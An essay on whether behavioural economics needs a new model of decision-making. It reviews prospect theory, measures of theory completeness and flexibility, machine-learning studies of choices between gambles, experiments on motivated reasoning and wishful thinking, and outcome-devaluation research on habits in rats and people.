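In *We don’t have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, the economist Jason Collins compares the growing list of cognitive biases to the fixes astronomers once made to an Earth-centred model of the universe. Greek astronomers explained why planets sometimes seem to turn back by adding epicycles, small circles whose centres travel around larger ones. Astronomers added other fixes for other mismatches until they put the sun in the middle and gave the planets elliptical orbits. Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases has more than 200 entries, and Collins regards them as 200 deviations from the wrong model.

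Collins gives the example of a person choosing a retirement plan. An adviser could suspect loss aversion, present bias, overconfidence or several other biases, some of which push in opposite directions, so the adviser can explain whatever the person does. When researchers tested 53 ways of getting people to go to the gym more often, experts' forecasts were unrelated to the results. In a similar study of vaccination, behavioural scientists could not predict which methods would work, although laypeople could. These results are good evidence that people can't use a list of biases to predict which bias will matter in a given case. They are weaker evidence against a formula with fixed parameters, which does make definite predictions.

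In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) criticise the formulas. They describe the history of the subject as a "repair program" for a single operation, weighting each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The original rule was to maximise expected money. But suppose a game pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected payment is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, which grows without limit, yet few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli repaired the rule by replacing money with its logarithm, which makes the game worth only $4 to someone with no other wealth. The Allais choices later conflicted with expected utility, and prospect theory transformed the probabilities as well as the money.

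Economists justify the corrections as more realistic, but Berg and Gigerenzer object that every correction makes the calculation longer. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about how people reason. An economist who only wants to predict choices can accept both points.

Their other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that extra parameters improve a model's fit to the data used to choose them, so the real test is how well the model predicts other data. When researchers chose prospect theory's parameters to suit 100 pairs of gambles, it matched the majority's choice in 99% of them. With the values Tversky and Kahneman had published in 1992, it matched only 75%. The priority heuristic, a rule of thumb that Gigerenzer helped to devise, compares the worst outcomes first and looks at other features only if those are close. It has no adjustable parameters and matched 85%.

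But when Plonsky, Apel and colleagues compared several theories on 48 new problems in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), the priority heuristic did worse than both versions of prospect theory they tried. It is still right to distinguish fit from prediction, but the simpler rule does not always predict better.

### What makes a correction ad hoc

If a model is only roughly right, researchers will keep finding anomalies for as long as they look, so we should expect a long list. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes an algorithm by Mullainathan and Rambachan that searches for choices expected utility can't explain. The algorithm rediscovered the Allais choices and found other anomalies that nobody had recorded, and people in experiments did violate the theory in those cases.

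The number of named biases is also a poor guide to the number of corrections. Loss aversion, for example, explains both why people refuse favourable coin tosses and why they ask high prices for mugs they own. Wikipedia can list these as two biases, but a model can represent both with one parameter, λ.

Adding something to a theory is reasonable if it leads to new predictions that turn out to be true. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated. When Mercury's orbit also drifted, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained the drift with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were corrections to Newton's account of the solar system, and they seemed equally good until astronomers looked for the planets.

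Present bias is a correction in economics that meets this standard, since it also predicts that people will want to lock their savings away from themselves. Berg and Gigerenzer's example of a bad correction is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of fairness, which adds one parameter for the discomfort of having more than others and another for the discomfort of having less. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. If people reject low offers, the new parameters can't be zero, and the parameters are then supposed to explain the rejections. This is circular unless the same values also predict behaviour in other games. The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked complained that Fehr and Schmidt used different values for different sets of data.

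Collins wants a theory that predicts when a bias will appear. In experiments by Sarah Brosnan and colleagues, chimpanzees were reluctant to swap a food they already had for another food, but they weren't reluctant to swap toys. With tools for getting food, the reluctance appeared only when there was food to get. A fixed λ can't produce this pattern. The researchers suggested that the tendency evolved because exchanges are risky when something important is at stake.

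Such a theory may not exist for human decisions in general. *Do We Need a New Theory of Decision Making?* (2022), a reply to Collins, suggests the model is messy because the mind is. It compares decision-making to a noisy committee in which the loudest group wins. If that is right, a set of partial models with many adjustments may be the best anyone can do.

The argument also doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. Greek astronomers were wrong about both the body at the centre and the shape of the orbits, and nobody could have identified either error from the number of epicycles. Conjecture's essay on entanglement blames the separation of values, beliefs and decisions. Collins blames mistaken assumptions about what people want and neglect of their limited computing power, and expects a better theory to keep some features of the rational-actor model. This position is closer to the limited-resources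 view than to entanglement.

### How much is left to explain

To judge whether a theory needs more corrections, we need to know how well any theory could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

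The data came from 179 students in Zurich, who named the sure amount of money they considered as good as each of 50 two-outcome gambles. The naive rule predicts that people will name the gamble's expected value. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers made a table of the average answer to each gamble and tested it on answers left out of those averages.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
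|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to each gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory still makes large errors, mostly because different students gave different answers to the same gamble. No formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities could predict those differences. So for these gambles, the list of corrections has practically stopped growing at four parameters. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the result comes from one set of unusually simple gambles.

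According to Liang, existing models are also nearly complete for some gambles with three outcomes and for average cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they fall well short of machine learning when people don't know the probabilities or are playing an unfamiliar game. When people try to imitate a series of coin flips, the better of two models that Fudenberg and colleagues tested is only 24% complete.

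### How much else the theory could fit

A theory could be nearly complete just because it is flexible enough to fit anything. To test for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated random answers to the 25 Zurich gambles that involve gains, keeping only sets of answers in which a clearly better gamble never gets a lower value. They then fitted prospect theory to each set and divided prospect theory's error by the error of the expected-value rule. The average of this ratio is the theory's restrictiveness. A score of 0 means the theory can fit any data of this kind, and a score of 1 means it fits no better than the expected-value rule.

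| Adjustable parameters | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of the value function (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Curve of the value function, one for weighting probabilities | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Two for weighting probabilities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 |

With all three parameters, prospect theory achieves on average 71% of the possible improvement on invented data, compared with 95% on real data. This gives the critics considerable support, since much of the theory's success with these gambles comes from its flexibility. But the theory fits real data better than invented data, so it has captured something about real people. It also fits invented data less well when the gambles have three outcomes, where its restrictiveness is 0.50.

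The table can also be used to judge a single correction. Adding a curved value function to the two weighting parameters raises completeness by 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, a loss that seems too large for the gain. Counting parameters would not reveal this, because some parameters add much more flexibility than others.

These figures assume the researcher can choose any parameters that suit the data. But economists who use prospect theory already know roughly what the parameters are, and Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, treats those values as part of the theory. Einsiedler drew parameters at random from a range based mainly on earlier estimates, rather than fitting them to the Zurich students, and checked how well the resulting formulas predicted their answers. The naive rule here is to guess halfway between the two prizes. For a 95%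 chance of 20 francs and otherwise nothing, the naive guess is 10 francs, while the students' average answer was 15.16.

| Theory | Completeness, fitted parameters | Completeness, parameters from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Prospect theory keeps about two-thirds of its completeness when its parameters come from earlier estimates instead of the new data. When Einsiedler drew the parameters evenly from the formula's usual range, it did worse than the naive guess, so the earlier estimates contain real knowledge about people. They also make the theory much more restrictive. On Einsiedler's scale, which differs from the one above, the formula alone has a restrictiveness of 0.14, and adding the earlier estimates raises this to 1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.949) = 0.956.

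Disappointment aversion is a rival correction in which people usually give less weight to the better prize than its probability warrants. It fits barely better than expected utility and predicts almost nothing when its parameters come from other studies. The critics' complaint is fair for this kind of correction, but much less fair for prospect theory. The estimates for prospect theory come from a survey of 166 papers, one of which reported the Zurich data. This weakens the test, but only slightly, because a single paper has little influence on the averages. The estimates also worked less well for losses.

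### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Experiments with a few dozen gambles may miss faults in a theory that show up in a larger collection. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier collection. They used neural networks, which can learn almost any function from enough data, but restricted some to the structure of a theory. A network restricted to expected utility, for example, could learn a utility function of any shape but had to multiply each outcome's utility by its stated probability.

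| Model | What it can learn | Predicts the more popular gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | any utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | any utility function and any weighting of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | when to use each of two utility functions and two weightings | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | anything | 84.8% |

The unrestricted network's advantage came mainly from processing both gambles together. Peterson and colleagues found that the value people give a gamble depends on the alternative, whereas expected utility and prospect theory give it the same value whatever the alternative is. Letting the utility of a prize depend on the other prizes in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly, but letting it depend on the prizes in the competing gamble improved them a lot.

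The mixture of theories builds this into a formula. It values a gamble as:

sum over outcomes of [*m* *u*₁(*x*) + (1 − *m*) *u*₂(*x*)] × [*n* *w*₁(*p*) + (1 − *n*) *w*₂(*p*)]

Here *x* is a prize and *p* its probability, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are utility functions, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are ways of weighting probabilities. Small networks look at both gambles and set *m* and *n* between 0 and 1. If *m* and *n* were constant, this would be ordinary prospect theory. One of the two utility functions turned out to be loss-averse, and one of the two weightings exaggerated small chances, so the older corrections reappeared as tendencies that come and go with the problem. (When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips the formula and uses a fixed probability of error.)

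The best models still mostly multiply a value by a weight, but they do not evaluate payoffs and probabilities independently. The choice between the two weightings depended most on the worst outcome and the number of possible losses. How much a 10% chance counts therefore depends on what people could lose. This is a failure of recombinability in any model that treats the weights as a separate part. It does not show that people's beliefs changed, because the experimenters told them the probabilities. The improvement over expected utility is also small, at less than three percentage points, although this measure ignores how large the majority was for each gamble.

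Cunningham (2024) would expect context to matter like this. In *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs*, he argues that psychologists' proposed laws, including loss aversion and probability weighting, have often failed outside the tasks that suggested them, because behaviour reflects what people have learned about each kind of situation. In his model, the conscious mind receives intuitive judgements without the evidence behind them, like a handler following a bloodhound. The dog can smell things the handler can't, but the handler can't tell the dog about facts that change what the scent means, so together they may go the wrong way. Cunningham hopes to explain many biases with this one mechanism, but predicting a particular bias requires knowing which clues usually go together in people's lives, and that is often hard to measure.

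### Starting from a different theory

If the starting model is wrong, a theory that starts elsewhere should predict better. Plonsky and colleagues tested this in a public competition. Teams had data on 210 choice problems and predicted how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. Some problems left out the probabilities, and in all of them people chose repeatedly and eventually saw the results.

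The organisers scored each model by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner, with 23.7, combined machine learning with BEAST, a theory in which people respond to expected value, how often they are likely to regret a choice, and four lesser influences. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, with 15.2.

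Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on problems where people knew the probabilities and had not yet seen any results. BEAST did better, scoring 15.2 against 7.2 for the better version of prospect theory. This is the best support in these studies for Berg and Gigerenzer's view that repairing expected utility is a poor way to build a theory. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had fitted BEAST to a wider range of problems. BEAST is also hardly a simple replacement, since it has six mechanisms, including expected value. It did worse than Peterson and colleagues' best network on their much larger collection of problems.

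Theories have another advantage over pure machine learning. Liang reports that flexible algorithms predict risky choices better than economic models when the training and test data come from the same setting, but worse when the choices are between new kinds of gambles. A model that explained nothing would probably not do well in unfamiliar settings.

### The same patterns without risk

A formula can predict well even if economists have misunderstood what its parameters mean. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea described gambles to people as sets of 100 boxes. For example, 10 boxes might contain $25 each and the rest nothing. The gamble pays whatever is in one box picked at random, while its "mirror" pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain.

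A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk should not affect how people value it. Yet people overvalued mirrors with money in only a few boxes and undervalued mirrors with money in most of them, much as they did with gambles. Oprea also found apparent loss aversion where nobody could lose anything. People who showed these patterns strongly with mirrors tended to do so with gambles too.

If Oprea is right, probability weighting and loss aversion result largely from difficulty in combining several numbers. The two corrections would then have a single cause, as the noisy-coding models suggest, and the list would get shorter. This would support the limited-resources view, but it would not help the case for entanglement much, because someone who struggles to average the contents of 100 boxes may still have separate values and beliefs.

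Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied that about three-quarters of Oprea's participants had made mistakes on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. A person who takes a mirror for a gamble will value it like one. Among participants who made no mistakes, typical valuations of mirrors were close to correct, while the usual pattern remained for gambles. Oprea stands by the original interpretation. Excluding participants who misread the instructions could hide a real effect, because they may also be the ones who find complicated payments hardest to value. A better test would make the difference between mirrors and gambles impossible to miss while keeping the arithmetic just as hard.

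### Prediction without separate parts

Centaur is a model of human behaviour with no built-in utilities, credences or decision rule. Marcel Binz and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a large language model further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

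Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Xie and Zhu removed the task descriptions and found that Centaur still predicted choices well, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in each participant's earlier choices. For example, someone who has pressed the left button six times in a row will probably press it again, and predicting this doesn't require knowing what the task is.

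Even without these problems, Centaur's accuracy would be weak evidence about whether values and beliefs are separate in people. A large enough network could learn to imitate a perfect maximiser of expected utility, but that wouldn't show that the maximiser had no utilities. To find out whether separate parts make predictions worse, researchers have to compare models that differ only in whether they keep the parts separate. Peterson and colleagues did this for gambles by relaxing one restriction at a time.

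## How far values shape beliefs and beliefs shape values

If people's values change their beliefs, the two are not causally independent. Experiments with gambles rarely show whether this happens, because the experimenter usually tells participants the probabilities. Psychologists and economists have looked for the effect by asking people to interpret evidence about politics or to report what they have just seen.

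### Gun control and arithmetic

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of made-up results. One version compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 223 cities | 75 cities |
| No ban | 107 cities | 21 cities |

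Crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of the others, so the cities with a ban did better. Anyone who compares only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with a ban and 107 without, will conclude the opposite. Some people saw the table with its headings swapped, which reversed the right answer, and others saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial.

In the gun-control versions, liberals and conservatives were both more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy and suggested that numerate people check the arithmetic only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

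Later studies have mostly not supported the finding about numerate people. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and did not find the larger gap among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested gun control and four other divisive topics on a large random sample of Americans. People were 9.3 points more likely to get the right answer when that answer suited their political identity, but numerate people did better whether it suited them or not. The question is not fully settled, because *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that higher cognitive ability generally helps people judge news but increases motivated judgement on some topics.

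### Different starting beliefs

Even the 9.3 points may not come from motivation. People on opposite sides of politics differ in their beliefs as well as their hopes, and people with different beliefs should react differently to the same evidence.

Suppose two people read that a study has found that gun bans reduce crime. Each thinks there is an even chance that the study was careful, in which case its result is correct, or careless, in which case its result is no better than a coin toss. One reader starts with a credence of 0.9 that bans reduce crime, and the other with 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the believer's credence that the study was careful should rise from 0.5 to 0.64, while the sceptic's should fall to 0.17. An observer would see the sceptic dismissing unwelcome evidence, but the calculation never mentions what either reader wants. (The sceptic does learn something, since their credence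 that bans work rises to 0.25.)

One remedy is to measure the starting beliefs. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked people about political questions before and after giving them imperfect hints, and compared their final beliefs with those Bayes' rule implied. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer and showed little sign of being more biased towards their own side.

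In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler found a way to make people's starting beliefs irrelevant. For one question, participants learned that the American murder rate was 54 per million in 2008 and had to estimate the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They had to give a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Someone who answered 50, for example, might then receive a message that the true figure was greater than 50. They had to judge whether it came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong.

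By this person's own account, the truth is as likely to be above 50 as below it. Both sources were therefore equally likely to send the message, and it gives no information about which one did. Thaler's model of a motivated reasoner adds a term to Bayes' rule:

log odds that the source is truthful = log odds before the message + log of the likelihood ratio + φ × (appeal of the message being true − appeal of its being false)

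The likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero. If φ is also zero, the message changes nothing. Any consistent difference between welcome and unwelcome messages has to come from the φ term or from a mistake in how people answered.

Of the 987 people who passed Thaler's attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two main American parties. On average, they thought a message that favoured their party was 9.1 points more likely to be true than one that went against it. Compared with messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, they trusted favourable messages 3.7 points more and unfavourable ones 4.8 points less. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler found the same result a year later with new participants.

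One innocent explanation is that people guessed hastily at first, then thought again when the message arrived and moved towards what they really believed. Thaler cannot rule this out, but people spent no longer on favourable messages (14.6 seconds) than on unfavourable ones (14.8 seconds).

He paid for accuracy throughout, since every answer affected a participant's chance of winning $10. But misjudging a message by 4.5 points would have cost a participant less than a cent on average, so the study provides little evidence about whether money removes the bias. In an earlier experiment by John Bullock and colleagues, small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, greatly reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Some apparent disagreement about facts evidently reflects party loyalty rather than different beliefs.

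### Seeing what is safe

Political beliefs come with years of history. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* by using beliefs less than a second old. In their first experiment, a striped patch appeared for 0.15 seconds, and people had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and in others a right tilt did. The answer had no effect on the shock, so people could gain only by reporting what they saw.

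They were less accurate when the pattern was the threatening one. The same thing happened in three online experiments that replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Threat and task | People | Accuracy lost on threatening patterns | Bonus for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, one tilted patch | 60 | 4.1 points | €1 or €20 |
| Money, one tilted patch | 221 | 16.5 points | £0.10 or £8 |
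| Money, eight tilted patches in a row | 426 | 4.3 points | £0.05 or £10 |
| Money, more red or blue dots | 407 | 8.5 points | £0.05 or £10 |

On average, people identified 78.1% of harmless patterns correctly and 69.8% of threatening ones. The bias was stronger when the pattern was harder to make out. That counts against the idea that fear simply makes people careless, because carelessness should reduce accuracy most when people can easily see that the pattern is threatening. When asked afterwards, 81% knew that their answers did not control the losses, and these people were about as biased as the rest. That counts against the idea that the bias came from a feeling of control.

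A larger bonus generally didn't shrink the bias, even though people took longer and said they concentrated harder. Engelmann and colleagues had expected it to, because they thought people would trade comfort against accuracy. In the experiment with one patch and money at stake, the bias cost people about £0.87 in expected winnings on threatening patterns when the bonus was £8. The larger bonus reduced the bias only in the dot experiment, and mainly among people who sometimes counted the dots. People who always counted had little bias to remove. A larger bonus seems to reduce the bias by getting people to collect better evidence, where it is available.

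The name "wishful thinking" is slightly misleading here, because fear seems to influence beliefs more than hope does. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, those who stood to lose money showed a bias of about 14 points, but those who stood to gain the same amounts were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern was the disappointing one. Fear usually seems to push beliefs in the comforting direction, so a walker who dreads a soaking is more likely to overlook a dark cloud than to imagine one, though some participants did lean towards the worst.

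The effect of stakes on attention does not fully explain these results, because a rationally inattentive agent's final credences still average out to its starting credence. In the shock experiment, half the patterns were threatening, but people's average credence that they had seen a threatening one was 48.6%, a small difference in the direction they would have liked.

### Means and ends

Showing that beliefs shape values is harder, because the factored model already lets beliefs change what people want as a means to something else. To show that an end has changed, we need a desire that outlasts the belief behind it, or one that shifts when the belief has nothing to do with what the person will get. Suppose someone gives up meat because they think it is bad for their heart, and a doctor later persuades them that it isn't. If they go back to steak, only a means has changed, but if they have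 come to find steak disgusting and still refuse it, the belief has helped to change an end.

Some psychologists doubt that people have settled preferences, and think people often construct them when asked. In the anchoring experiment with social security numbers, by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, the number influenced students' offers, but almost all of them still offered more for a keyboard than for a trackball. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". In another of their experiments, people listened to an unpleasant noise and said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. They then named the lowest payment they would accept, which averaged about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

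Later studies found weaker effects. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that could have been chance. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis found very little anchoring for ordinary goods and lotteries. Even the original results concern the price people put on a nuisance, which they can be unsure of even when their dislike of it hasn't changed.

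Choice blindness is a more direct case of a belief changing a preference. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph and asked why they had picked it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and often explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. In a later study, participants saw the same pairs a second time, and the swap made them more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. The same group altered people's answers to a political survey and found that some of their attitudes were still different a week later. The false belief in these experiments is about the person's own past choice, which has no bearing on how attractive a face is or how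 good a policy would be.

Real choices may have a similar effect. In 1956 Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to take home, and rate them all again. The second time, they rated the chosen appliance higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists repeated the experiment many times and usually concluded that people had talked themselves into liking what they chose.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone really likes one poster at 6 out of 10 and another at 4, but her ratings vary by a point either way. One day she rates both posters 5, so an experimenter picks them as a close pair and asks her to choose. She takes the one she really prefers. When she rates them again, she will on average give them 6 and 4, so choosing will seem to have pushed them two points apart, though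 her preferences are the same as before. Chen and Risen also had people rate everything twice before choosing, and the ratings of the items they later chose and rejected still spread apart.

This objection undermines fifty years of experiments, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to measure how much more the ratings spread when the choice comes between them than when it does not. Adi Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that dealt with the problem and found a remaining effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem by using a sham choice. Participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too quickly to read, but were shown only nonsense. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had picked, but not to places a computer had picked for them.

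So choosing seems to change preferences a little, mostly between things people liked about equally. It is less clear whether it changes *ends*. Someone who believes they picked Greece over Thailand may conclude that they must like Greece, and report that. They would then have changed a belief about their own tastes, which fits easily into the factored model. The political attitudes that lasted a week are harder to explain this way, though ends usually last much longer than a week.

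### Two ways to keep the parts

The evidence that values affect beliefs is stronger, and defenders of the factored model have two replies that accept it.

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinking is compatible with Bayesian updating. When people adopt a goal, evidence makes them feel better or worse than they expected. Melnikoff and Strohminger think that people treat these feelings as further evidence, and that the feelings tend to support whatever conclusion suits the goal. Suppose a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both start with a credence of 0.5 that a man is guilty, and hear testimony that is equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent. Each feels slightly better than expected on hearing the parts that help their case, and takes that feeling to be one and a half times as likely if their side is right as if it is wrong. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly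 to what they heard and felt, the prosecutor's credence in guilt rises to 0.6 and the defence lawyer's falls to 0.4.

*A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* (Borghi and Shankar, 2025), written for the Institute for Replication, describes the evidence from the five experiments as compelling. But the arithmetic alone would fit almost any bias. Michael Thaler's extra term has the form of a signal, so the same data could come from a Bayesian with an additional piece of evidence or from someone who departs from Bayes' rule. The theory has content only if researchers can measure the feelings independently and show that beliefs follow them. And if the lift comes from wanting to win, it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of guilt, even if the multiplication is correct.

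*Valence & Beliefs*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), gives the other reply. Byrnes describes the brain as having one system that learns to predict what the senses will report and another that selects which thoughts and actions to pursue. The predicting system corrects itself when it is wrong, whatever the person wants, so people don't keep opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full. But desires influence where people look and what they think about, and so affect what the predicting system learns from. Someone who would like to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to believe it, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read fifty stories, and come to believe it through ordinary learning.

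The same thing can happen in thought alone. Someone who wants to open a coconut can easily keep thinking of ways to do it, because each idea comes with the pleasant thought of an open coconut. An engineer imagining how their own design might fail has an unpleasant thought in mind throughout and tends to stop early. Kunda (1990) had already proposed that motives work through the strategies people use to find and evaluate beliefs. Byrnes also explains why the bias is worse in some areas. People seldom deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they soon get wet if they are wrong, whereas a mistaken opinion about politics has almost no consequences for them.

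This explains well how people come to hold partisan beliefs and why the inventor resists a colleague's questions. It explains the striped patches less well, because they disappeared in 0.15 seconds and the person could not look for reassuring ones. Desire could still affect which part of a fading impression people dwell on, but selecting evidence in that way differs very little from distorting it.

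Byrnes himself describes a second route that is closer to entanglement. He thinks the brain sorts things into concepts partly by how good or bad they feel. Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology may sincerely deny that Scientology is a religion, because for them a religion is partly something they like. People asked whether a dancer they dislike is talented find it hard to judge the dancing alone. In these cases the feeling helps form the belief, rather than distorting a neutral belief that was already there. Byrnes adds that people can learn to correct for this, which resembles Conjecture's claim that a clean belief takes work.

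### One credence or several

Both replies can be tested. If Byrnes's first route fully explains the bias, the bias should disappear when an experimenter controls what people look at and think about. If Melnikoff and Strohminger are right, it should disappear when people's feelings are the same, or when people learn that a feeling has some other cause, such as a drug. A bias that survived both tests would suggest that desires affect beliefs directly.

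Even that would establish only causal entanglement. Testing the more radical claim, that people have no single credence for a value to distort, requires several measurements of the same belief. After a threatening patch, an experimenter could ask how confident the person is, offer bets on the tilt with different prizes, and record how surprised they are by the answer. If all of these measurements give 48.6%, the factored model, with an added arrow from values to beliefs, describes the person well. If each gives a different number, and the differences depend on the stakes and recur when the experimenter repeats the questions, then no single credence fits. The person's choices would violate Savage's axiom P4, which requires that the prize not affect which event a person bets on, and noise could not explain the violation.

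Two existing experiments each ran a small part of this test, and both results favour a single credence. In the shock experiment, people's paid confidence ratings shifted about as much as their left-or-right answers did. In Michael Thaler's experiment, half the participants could also revise their original guess after the message. They followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages that didn't, but this difference almost disappeared once Thaler allowed for how far they trusted each message. Their politics had affected how much they believed the source, and they then used that belief in the ordinary way to revise their guesses.

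## Whether brains and trained networks keep the parts apart

People whose hopes distort a belief may still store the two separately. Researchers can test for separate storage in animals by changing how much an animal wants something, without letting the animal practise getting it again, and then seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### Spoiling the reward

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the original test of this kind, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets several times, and after each meal received an injection that made them ill. Another group received pellets and injections at unrelated times. When the rats got the lever back, those that had learned to dislike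 the pellets pressed it less than the others did.

No pellets arrived during this last stage, so a rat could not learn from their taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A rat that presses less must therefore be combining two things it learned at different times, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are disgusting. The illness changed its record of what pellets are worth but not its record of what the lever does. A rat that presses as often as before is acting on something it stored in training that the illness did not alter, which psychologists call a habit. In a 1982 experiment by Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less after illness had put them off the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 did not.

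Making a reward less attractive can reduce one of a rat's actions without reducing another. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a sugar solution. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the others did the reverse. After a single session with sugar, eight rats immediately received an injection that made them ill, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, rats performed the first action less if they had tasted the sugar again before the test.

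These rats seem to have had more than one record of what sugar was worth, and a single bout of illness changed only one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the factored model, which gives each outcome one utility for every purpose. Long training doesn't always produce habits. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats remained sensitive to the value of the food when the reward depended on how many times they pressed.

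### Habits in people

Only one early experiment showed that longer training turns people's actions into habits. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day pressed less.

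Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 6 or 99 practice trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students. More practice did not make students more likely to press the pedal they no longer needed. Two of the other failures were attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

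Many participants kept pressing after either amount of training, so some researchers replied that one day is enough to form a habit in this task. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps because they had stopped eating before they were full or planned to save what they earned for later. The team therefore used money, and spoiled one of two rewards by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day. The 36 who adjusted least to the change also rated the spoiled reward as more pleasant than the others did. In the team's reanalysis of two of the earlier snack experiments, people who still liked the snack had also adjusted less.

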